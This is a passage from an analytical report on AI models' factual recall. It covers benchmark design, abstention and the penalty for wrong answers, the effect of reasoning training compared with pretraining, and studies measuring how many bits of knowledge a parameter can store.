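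SimpleQA Verified shows how much the choice of questions can affect scores. Its question filtering used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Compared with the original test, F1 fell by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, but rose by 2.9 for o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-4o by 16.7 points on the original test and 20.7 on the filtered one, so the choice of questions added 4 points to the apparent progress between the two models.

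OpenAI's writers selected the original questions to be hard for versions of GPT-4, which probably lowered GPT-4o's score at launch. As a check, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models, which were not used in the selection. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 35.0%, slightly below GPT-4o's, so the questions were hard for Anthropic's models too. Selection may account for several points of the rise in scores since GPT-4o, but not for most of it.

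### Models that decline to answer

Differences in how often models decline to answer have a much larger effect on some comparisons. Epoch AI's page *SimpleQA Verified* reports these rates from the institute's own runs in which models saw only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku therefore could not have scored more than 18%, even if it had known most of the answers.

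In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction that describes the test as "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong and asks for a single best guess. It chose the wording after trying nine instructions and the bare question on 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining to answer fell from 15% to below 1%. Epoch AI then retired all its older scores, which had partly measured willingness to guess.

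The new scores are better for comparing what models can recall, but they include lucky guesses. These should be rare when the answer is an obscure footballer's name and more common when it is a small number or a well-known city.

Abstention distorts the table of best scores less than it distorts lower rankings and comparisons between companies. GPT-4o declined 1% of the original questions and o1-preview 9%, so the top scores came from models that nearly always answered. A Claude model could appear to have learned thousands of facts just because Anthropic had trained it to decline less often.

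### Contaminated and search-assisted scores

OpenAI published SimpleQA with its answers, so copies can end up in training data. Contamination is harder to define for a recall test than for a mathematics test, because a model is supposed to learn the facts in training. But if it learns them from the test itself, its score is a poor guide to its knowledge of other, equally obscure facts. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

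Scores obtained with search can also enter the record unnoticed. The website LLM Stats ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first on SimpleQA with 97.1%, but developers reported all 44 scores on its list themselves. Wizwand's *Factuality on SimpleQA* lists 27% for the same model before post-training. Post-training is very unlikely to add 70 points of recall, and Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score nearly 100% on SimpleQA Verified. The 97.1% was therefore almost certainly obtained with search.

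### AA-Omniscience and the penalty for wrong answers

Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience to test professional knowledge and to penalise wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct.

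Jackson and colleagues used an automated system based on a language model instead of hiring writers. The system drew facts from authoritative publications, wrote questions about them, and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by asking for a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough, so this test too may understate the knowledge of models from 2025.

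The main score, called the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and partially correct answers and declined questions count as zero. A guess with probability q of being right therefore changes the expected number of points by 2q − 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when q is above 50%. Under F1, Claude Opus 4 would have gained from any guess with more than a 14% chance of being right, and under plain accuracy, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score.

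The leaders have changed greatly since the launch. The September 2026 figures come from the leaderboard accompanying Jackson and colleagues' paper. The late 2026 figures come from version 1.1, for which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

| Date | Questions | Highest accuracy | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (November 2025) | 6,000 | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
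| September 2026 | 6,000 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Late 2026 (version 1.1) | 3,000 | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

In each row of the table, the model with the highest index is not the most accurate one. To see how the two rankings can differ, let A be accuracy and H the hallucination rate, meaning the share of the remaining questions that a model gets wrong. Then:

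index / 100 = A − H(1 − A)

This formula supplies the figures marked "about" below.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), version 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), version 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |

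Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 9% more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Fable 5.1 is probably the more useful source of facts for a user who can check the answers, while Carbon is safer for someone who will act on them unchecked.

The index can rise substantially without any gain in knowledge. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3's. At 50% accuracy, a drop that large would add 19 points to the index even if the model answered no more questions correctly.

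A low hallucination rate alone is even weaker evidence of knowledge. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that presumably declined to answer almost every question. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has a lower rate than Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% compared with 11%, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon's index is not among the top three, so by the formula its accuracy must be below 50%.

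Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score zero on the index, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 at launch. Artificial Analysis now counts the index's two components separately in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. A model that always declined would earn the full 5% but none of the 10%.

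Most of the questions are private, which limits contamination. Across 86 models, the average index on the public questions was 0.2 points lower than on the private ones. If many developers had trained on the public questions, the public scores should have been higher.

### The FACTS Parametric test

Google DeepMind released another closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, in December 2025 as one of four in its FACTS suite. It has 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions on subjects that interest users, all answerable from Wikipedia. A typical question asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The score is plain accuracy, so there is no penalty for guessing.

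Gemini 3 Pro led the suite at launch, averaging 68.8% over the four tests. On the Parametric test it made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On SimpleQA Verified the error rate fell 39% between the two models, from 45.5% to 27.9%. The similar drops make it less likely that Google's gain came from training on SimpleQA questions. However, both tests rely heavily on Wikipedia, so a developer could raise both scores by giving Wikipedia more weight in pretraining, without improving recall of much else.

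### How fast recall has improved

AA-Omniscience draws on professional and academic sources, and scores on it have risen even faster. The best accuracy on the same 6,000 questions went from 39% to 67% in ten months, or about 34 points a year. MMLU scores, corrected for guessing, rose by at most 23 points a year before they plateaued.

More guessing explains very little of this difference. GPT-5 attempted about 88% of the questions in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1 attempted about 91% in September 2026. Newer training data also gave the later model only a small advantage, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts that first became available in 2025. However, facts from 2023 or 2024 may have been easier to learn because they appeared in more documents by the time developers trained the later models.

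Scores rose quickly partly because of where they started. Researchers chose these questions so that the models of the day would get many wrong. Scores usually follow an S-curve as models' knowledge improves, and the rise from 39% to 67% covers the steepest part. The same improvement in knowledge would add fewer points near 90%.

Scores on competition mathematics still rose much faster over a similar period. Between GPT-4o and OpenAI's models of early 2025, the best SimpleQA score in the table rose from 38.2% to 62.5%, while the AIME score rose from 9.3% to the 87.3% of o3-mini. One way to allow for the S-curve is to compare odds, the ratio of correct answers to all others. The odds rose by a factor of 2.7 on SimpleQA and 67 on the AIME. These factors measure relative progress only roughly, because the two tests' curves may differ in steepness, but the gap is very large. Recall has improved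 slowly compared with competition mathematics, but not compared with the exams that came before SimpleQA.

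## Comparing models before and after reasoning training

Comparing a model from before reasoning training with one from after it is the better way to see how that training affects recall. The comparison is best when both models share the same pretrained weights, because only the later stages of training can then explain a change in score. The highest-scoring models on any test differ in size, data and every stage of training, so comparing their scores can't show which of these raised recall.

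These comparisons need a fairer unit than percentage points, because a model that already scores 88% on MMLU can gain 12 points at most. Error reduction is the net share of the earlier model's errors that the later model avoids:

error reduction = (later score − earlier score) / (100% − earlier score)

A rise from 88% to 91% removes a quarter of the errors, and so does a rise from 20% to 40%. Blind guessing on multiple-choice tests doesn't change the share of errors removed, because it cuts both models' errors by the same proportion, which is a quarter when there are four options.

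### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek-AI built two reasoning models on V3-Base, which has 671 billion total parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the first, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program rewarded correct answers in the right format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, cutting the error rate by 74%.

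R1-Zero scored 30.3% on SimpleQA. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model of the same size, can be used to roughly estimate the score of V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. Before post-training, V3.2 scored 28.3% on SimpleQA Verified, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, and 27% on the original SimpleQA, according to Wizwand. If V3-Base scored about the same, reasoning training removed about 5% of its errors on SimpleQA, compared with three-quarters of its errors on the AIME.

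MMLU falls between the two. V3.2 scored 87.8% before post-training and the finished R1 scored 90.8%, so R1 made a quarter fewer errors. If faulty questions limit a perfect model to about 94%, this gain is about half of the improvement that was possible.

DeepSeek-AI trained R1 from V3-Base in four stages and tested the model after each one.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1: fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples | Stage 2: reinforcement learning on reasoning | Stage 3: fine-tuning on broader data | Stage 4: mixed reinforcement learning (R1) |
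|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | 88.8% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA | 30.3% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

After stage 1, the model answered 17.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, 12.5 points below R1-Zero, although both started from the same weights. Reinforcement learning in stage 2 then raised the score to 28.2%. A Chinese version of SimpleQA showed the same pattern, with 66.4% for R1-Zero, 58.8% after stage 1 and 64.2% after stage 2.

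The 10-point gain in SimpleQA from stage 1 to stage 2, which was larger than the gain on GPQA, probably came from reversing damage done by the brief fine-tuning. That fine-tuning had probably made the model worse at producing facts that its weights still held, or more inclined to decline. No later stage took SimpleQA above R1-Zero's score. Post-training alone can evidently move a SimpleQA score by more than 10 points, which is a reason to distrust comparisons based on a single pair of releases.

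V3-Base's pretraining data also included plenty of reasoning. It contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. This may have made the AIME gain easier, but AI-generated text doesn't seem to be essential. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a trillion-parameter model whose developers tried to remove such text from its pretraining data. The model had not been trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began, and it reached 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

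### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI has not published how it built o1, but Epoch AI considers GPT-4o its likely predecessor. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports 38.2% for GPT-4o and 47% for o1, an error reduction of 14%. More guessing can't explain o1's higher score, because GPT-4o answered nearly every question and o1 declined about 9% of them.

The gain on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, was much larger. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 reports that GPT-4o answered 28% of the questions correctly and o1 answered 55%, so the share not answered correctly fell by 38%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-4o got 35% right and o1 got 73% right.

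If the two models do share a base, this is good evidence against the claim that reasoning training adds little to recall. Thinking may have helped o1 produce facts that GPT-4o had stored but could not recall, or OpenAI may have given o1 newer or better data, and the scores fit either explanation.

### Reasoning training measured in compute

On mathematics and science, o1's lead over GPT-4o was far larger. Epoch AI expressed it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which GPT-4o's pretraining compute would have had to grow to match o1's score. The calculation has five steps:

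1. Collect the training compute and test scores of several models in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-curve that gives the score for any amount of compute.
3. Choose a reasoning model and the model that its developer probably built it from.
4. Find the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute there.
5. Divide that compute by what the developer actually spent on the earlier model.

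Suppose the curve gives 50% at 10²⁵ FLOP and 75% at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the earlier model used 10²⁵ FLOP and the reasoning model scores 75%, the compute-equivalent gain is 10.

The result for o1 on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Epoch AI also applied the method to the hardest level of MATH and to a mock AIME, and found roughly tenfold gains for early reasoning models. For the change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. In the Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

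Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. The curves rest on few models, and some of the pairs are guesses. The method also ignores improvements in pretraining over the same period, so it could understate the gain. The gain also varies by test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking, it was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA.

None of the three tests is a pure recall test, so the tenfold figure doesn't directly measure recall of facts. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on a wider range of benchmarks, and about 10% of these showed essentially no improvement. GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, showed very little. This task depends partly on knowing what places look like, although Epoch AI suggests that weak image processing may be the bottleneck.

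### GPT-4.5 against small reasoning models

For GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead scaled up pretraining and left out reasoning training. The company called it its largest model, built it on GPT-4o, and used similar fine-tuning and human feedback. The change wasn't perfectly controlled, because OpenAI also scaled up post-training and introduced training techniques that used data from smaller models.

The table compares it with three small reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), two of them have 117 billion and 21 billion total parameters. MMMLU is a translation of MMLU into 14 languages. For the reasoning models, the first three columns show scores at the high reasoning setting.

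| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MMMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 53.6% | 81.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 87.3% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.5 scores much higher than the other models on SimpleQA and much lower on mathematics. The smallest model nearly matches GPT-4.5 on GPQA but answered about a ninth as many SimpleQA questions correctly. Reasoning training can therefore make up for a lack of stored facts on a hard science exam, at least when the exam is multiple-choice, but not on SimpleQA.

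GPT-4.5, the larger model, removed 39% of GPT-4o's errors on SimpleQA, 38% on GPQA, 30% on the AIME and 19% on MMMLU. The odds of a correct answer rose more on the AIME, by a factor of 5.7, than on SimpleQA, by a factor of 2.7. More pretraining therefore helped about as much with solving problems as with recalling facts, whereas reasoning training helped much less with recall than with problem solving.

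Comparing o1 with GPT-4.5 also gives a crude estimate of o1's compute-equivalent gain on SimpleQA. In log-odds, which turn the S-curve into a straight line, o1's gain over GPT-4o is 36% of GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 used m times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, o1's gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by m^0.36. That is 2.3 if m was 10 and 5.3 if m was 100, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 9 on GPQA. OpenAI hasn't published m, and this calculation attributes GPT-4.5's entire gain to compute. If better data produced some of it, o1's gain would be equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

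The two gpt-oss models had similar post-training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size. The larger model scores 4 points higher on the AIME and 9 points higher on GPQA, and answers two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly. But it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, and its training took almost ten times as many processor-hours. It therefore probably saw several times as many tokens, so the comparison tests the combined effect of size and data.

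### DeepSeek-V4 before and after post-training

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the most informative comparison because it reports scores for two model sizes before and after post-training. The scores after post-training in this table use the maximum thinking setting.

| Test | Flash, before | Flash, after | Error reduction | Pro, before | Pro, after | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 68.3% | 86.2% | 56% | 73.5% | 87.5% | 53% |
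| SimpleQA Verified | 30.1% | 34.1% | 6% | 55.2% | 57.9% | 6% |

Post-training removed more than half of the errors on MMLU-Pro but only about 6% of those on SimpleQA Verified, and these proportions were nearly the same for both model sizes. It brought the smaller model close to Pro on MMLU-Pro, cutting Pro's lead from 5.2 points to 1.3, but left most of the gap in factual recall on SimpleQA Verified, where the lead fell only from 25.1 points to 23.8.

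The two sets of scores aren't fully comparable. Before post-training, the models were given 25 solved examples, and their answers had to match the reference exactly. Exact matching would count some correct answers as wrong, but the examples teach a model to give a brief answer every time. With thinking off, the finished models scored 7 and 10 points below their base versions, so whether scores rise or fall after post-training depends on the thinking setting. A gain of 3 or 4 points is too small to show that post-training improved recall.

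Pro's lead over Flash in the base scores was also much larger on obscure facts. It was 29 points on FACTS Parametric but only 3 on TriviaQA, an older set of easier questions.

The same divergence appears between models from different companies. DeepSeek-AI compared Pro with five other leading models, all with thinking turned on. On the February 2026 round of HMMT, a mathematics tournament, the six models scored between 89% and 98%. On SimpleQA Verified, they scored between 37% and 76%. GPT-5.4 had the highest mathematics score, 97.7%, but scored 45.3% on the factual questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 75.6%. Some of the spread on SimpleQA Verified must come from differences in how often the models decline to answer.

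### The hallucination rates of o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which both gave more wrong answers than o1. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives the first two columns below. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly.

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, of questions attempted |
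|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

OpenAI says o4-mini's result on PersonQA was expected, because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. It says o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong, but adds that it needs more research to understand the cause.

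The figures support the account of o3. For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This would be expected if o3 guessed on questions that o1 was unsure about, so its doubled hallucination rate does not show that it knew less. Its 2-point lead on SimpleQA does not show that it knew more either, because o1 would have matched o3 by guessing on the questions it declined and getting about a fifth of them right.

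Model size is the most likely reason o4-mini scored 29 points below o3. Abstention can't explain the gap, because both models answered nearly every question. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, so no one outside the company can say how much smaller o4-mini is.

o1 itself provides a warning about abstention. OpenAI's February 2025 card for GPT-4.5 gave it 55% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate on PersonQA, and the April card gave 47% and 16%. OpenAI says that the April figures come from the latest version of o1 and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. The share of attempted questions that o1 got right barely changed, from 73% to 75%, but the share it attempted fell from 75% to 63%. Accuracy therefore fell by 8 points with no sign of lost knowledge, and that is almost as large as the whole difference between GPT-4o and o1 on SimpleQA.

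### Newer data and uncertain base models

Developers often change the pretrained model as well as the reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If so, comparing GPT-4o with o3 would also measure whatever GPT-4.1 had learned. DeepSeek-AI trained the released version of DeepSeek-V3 partly on the output of an early R1. That version therefore already had some reasoning training, and comparing it with the finished R1 would understate the effect of that training.

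Newer training data can raise recall scores as much as any part of post-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, before any post-training, the V4.1-Flash base model scored 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified, 12 points above the V4-Flash base model, and describes the newer model's training data as more diverse. Anyone who compared V4-Flash with a reasoning model built on V4.1-Flash, without knowing that the base had changed, would credit those 12 points to reasoning training. o1 leads GPT-4o by 9 points on SimpleQA, but OpenAI has not said whether the two models share a base.

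## How many facts a model can store: theory and synthetic data

To study how far size alone limits recall, researchers train small models on invented facts, so that they know exactly which facts each model saw and how often. In the best-known of these experiments, models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Models trained on web text probably store much less, and the reasons for that explain more about recall scores than the limit does.

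### Why an arbitrary fact takes up space

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses founding years as an example. If a model can only narrow an institution's founding to between 1500 and 2025, about 500 years are possible. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities, so the exact year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Reasoning can't supply those bits, because nothing in the question determines the year.

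Unlike an isolated fact, a rule applies to many cases. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, but one short procedure multiplies any of them. A model that has learned the procedure can write out the steps instead of storing a million products. This is the theoretical reason to expect reasoning training to help much more with mathematics than with obscure facts.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a short proof that arbitrary facts need space. Suppose a model has W parameters of b bits each. It has at most 2^(bW) possible settings, and each setting produces one set of answers. If there are K questions with V possible answers each, there are V^K possible sets of answers. A model that could learn any of these sets must therefore satisfy:

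bW ≥ K log₂ V

For a million founding years, the right-hand side is about 9 million bits, so a model with 16-bit parameters needs at least 560,000 parameters. Experiments are needed to measure how close trained models come to this minimum.

### Counting bits in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a set of random attributes. They turned these into short English biographies, with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and trained models on nothing else. The attributes contain a known amount of information:

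| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds no information because each employer has one headquarters, so the employer determines the city. Names add a few bits per person, since the model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names have entries.

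Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model had learned by the probability it gave to each correct value. If an attribute has D equally likely values and the model gives the correct one a probability of q, it has learned log₂(D × q) bits. A birth city has 200 possible values, so a probability of 1/200 is no better than guessing and counts as zero bits. A probability of 50% counts as 6.64 bits, and certainty counts as the full 7.64. This measure counts partial knowledge, which a tally of right answers would miss, and ignores the filler words in the biographies.

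The models used the GPT-2 architecture, had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and were trained on each fact 1,000 times, mostly in different wording. Each appearance of a fact is called an exposure. The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. The number of layers and their width made little difference, and other common architectures gave similar results.

After Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people, the models could also produce most of what they had stored about the other half. But when each person had only one fixed biography, the models still encoded (stored) nearly 2 bits per parameter but could recall (produce when asked) almost none of it.

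### What changes the capacity

Capacity depended strongly on how often each fact appeared during training and on what else was in the training data. Several figures below are calculated from factors that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Condition | Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Biographies only | 100 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk data | 100 | 0.05 |
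| Seven-eighths junk data | 300 | 0.3 |
| Seven-eighths junk data | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Junk data, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | 0.5 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits after training | 1,000 | 2 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Mixture of 32 experts, per total parameter | 1,000 | 1.5 |

The junk data were biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. When the model saw each useful biography 100 times, adding the junk cut its capacity for useful facts to about a twentieth. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm, so the loss came from the number of new facts rather than the amount of extra text. Starting each useful biography with a special marker recovered much of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. Better data can evidently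 greatly improve recall without extra parameters, which may partly explain the higher recall of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's base model.

Quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits, makes a model cheaper to run. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding to 4 cut it by more than half. Heavily compressing a model before serving it might therefore remove some of its knowledge, although the researchers tested only one compression method.

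The mixture-of-experts result suggests that recall depends more on a model's total parameters than on its active ones. The model used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. If capacity followed active parameters, its capacity would have been about 11 times lower than that of a dense model of the same total size, but it was only 1.3 times lower. On this evidence, the knowledge limits of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Flash should differ in line with their total parameters.

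### Other estimates of capacity

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token contained 11 bits and each string 704. As they added more strings, the total number of bits a model memorised rose, then levelled off at an amount proportional to the model's size. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

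The two estimates measure different things, so they don't conflict. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model remembered about meaningless strings, which it only had to continue in their original order. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts attached to names. Their models also had to use some parameters to handle English sentences, which the estimate didn't count, and to link each fact to many different wordings. The 3.6-bit figure is closer to a limit on raw storage, and the 2-bit figure is more relevant to answering questions.

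A more recent paper seems at first to overturn both. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer model that could perfectly memorise a set of random facts, using up to 40,000 exposures and tuning the training settings much more carefully. They found that the model's width needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they suggest that large models may have much more capacity than earlier work indicated.

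However, this result doesn't count the parameters in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every item in the model's vocabulary. Every entity in these experiments had its own entry, so the table grew with the number of facts. The largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits, and the model had 4,617 parameters outside the table. Each of those would have had to store more than 150 bits to hold all the facts, which is more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all the larger sets, almost the same as Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. They haven't tested whether the logarithmic result holds for a table of fixed size, which ordinary language models have.

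A similar caution applies to theory. According to Basareh and colleagues, *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) proves that a model can memorise N facts with roughly √N parameters. A million yes-or-no facts would then need about 1,000 parameters. By the counting argument, each parameter would have to hold about 1,000 bits, far more than any parameter in a real model holds.

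### Real facts and repeated training

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on real facts from a table of 10 million companies, such as a company's founding date or legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them. Like the other researchers, they found that capacity grew in proportion to model size. A line fitted to models with at most 38 million non-embedding parameters predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

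Repetition mattered here too. Capacity C rose with the number of passes through the data, E, and levelled off at about 1,000 passes:

C = C* − a · e^(−bE)

C* is the capacity after unlimited training, and a and b are fitted constants. With fewer than about 35 passes over the training data, the models memorised almost nothing accurately. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, an online database, would take 100 passes and a model with about a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact. General pretraining usually makes only one pass, so a model sees a fact that appears on a handful of web pages only a handful of times.

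### How much a 10-billion-parameter model could hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters could store 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. The estimate by Morris and colleagues would raise this limit to 36 billion bits. The table shows how many facts would fit if storing names took no space.

| Fact | Bits each | Number at 2 bits per parameter | Number at 1 bit per parameter |
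|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year within a 500-year range | 9 | 2.2 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Birth date, as in the invented biographies | 16 | 1.2 billion | 620 million |
| Complete invented biography | 47.6 | 420 million | 210 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. Yet the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored only 30.1% on SimpleQA Verified, whose questions come from a set based mostly on Wikipedia. Even at the 1.5 bits per parameter measured for mixtures of experts, Flash could hold more than 400 billion bits, about 30 times the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, so the size of Wikipedia alone can't explain why it missed most of the questions.

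### Why real models store less

Flash learned from the whole web, not just from Wikipedia, and rare facts competed with everything else. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) measured this competition by mixing 10,000 invented biographies into web text. Biographies made up 1% of the mix, and some appeared much more often than others. The frequency at which a model could recall a biography with 80% accuracy fell as models grew, in proportion to model size raised to the power −1.152. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts roughly 14 times as rare.

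A rough argument explains this. A model's error on web text falls with its size M in proportion to M^(−α), so the benefit of each extra parameter falls in proportion to M^(−(α+1)). Training favours storing a fact only if it appears often enough that storing it reduces total error more than using the same parameters for something else. A small model can reduce error more by learning common patterns, so it doesn't store rare facts. In a large model, further improvement on common patterns reduces error less, so rarer facts become worth storing. The measured α of 0.283 predicts an exponent of −1.283, fairly close to the observed −1.152. Increasing a model's size can therefore improve recall even when the model already has ample room for the facts in a test.

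Learning skills also leaves a model less room for facts. When Lu and colleagues trained a model to classify sentences and memorise company facts at the same time, it memorised fewer facts. Li argues that better training methods can shrink the part of a model that handles reasoning and language, but can't reduce the space that facts need. The freed space could let a new model recall more facts than an older one of the same size.

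Later training can also erase facts. One of Lu and colleagues' models learned to name book authors with 76% accuracy, but after further training on the longitudes of companies, it could not name any author correctly. Pretraining mixes its material, which should make forgetting less severe, but a fact that appears only early in the run may still be lost.

### Why accuracy may rise with the logarithm of size

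Some facts appear far more often than others, which affects how quickly scores rise with model size. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) states that the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to k^(−α), with α close to 1. The tenth most common word is therefore about a tenth as frequent as the most common one.

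Suppose that facts follow the same law with α equal to 1, and that a model stores the K most frequently mentioned facts out of a total of M. The share of all mentions that these facts account for is:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ ln K / ln M

If K grows in proportion to model size, or to any fixed power of it, this share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size. But accuracy follows that line only if a test asks about facts as often as people mention them. With a billion facts in total, the approximation gives:

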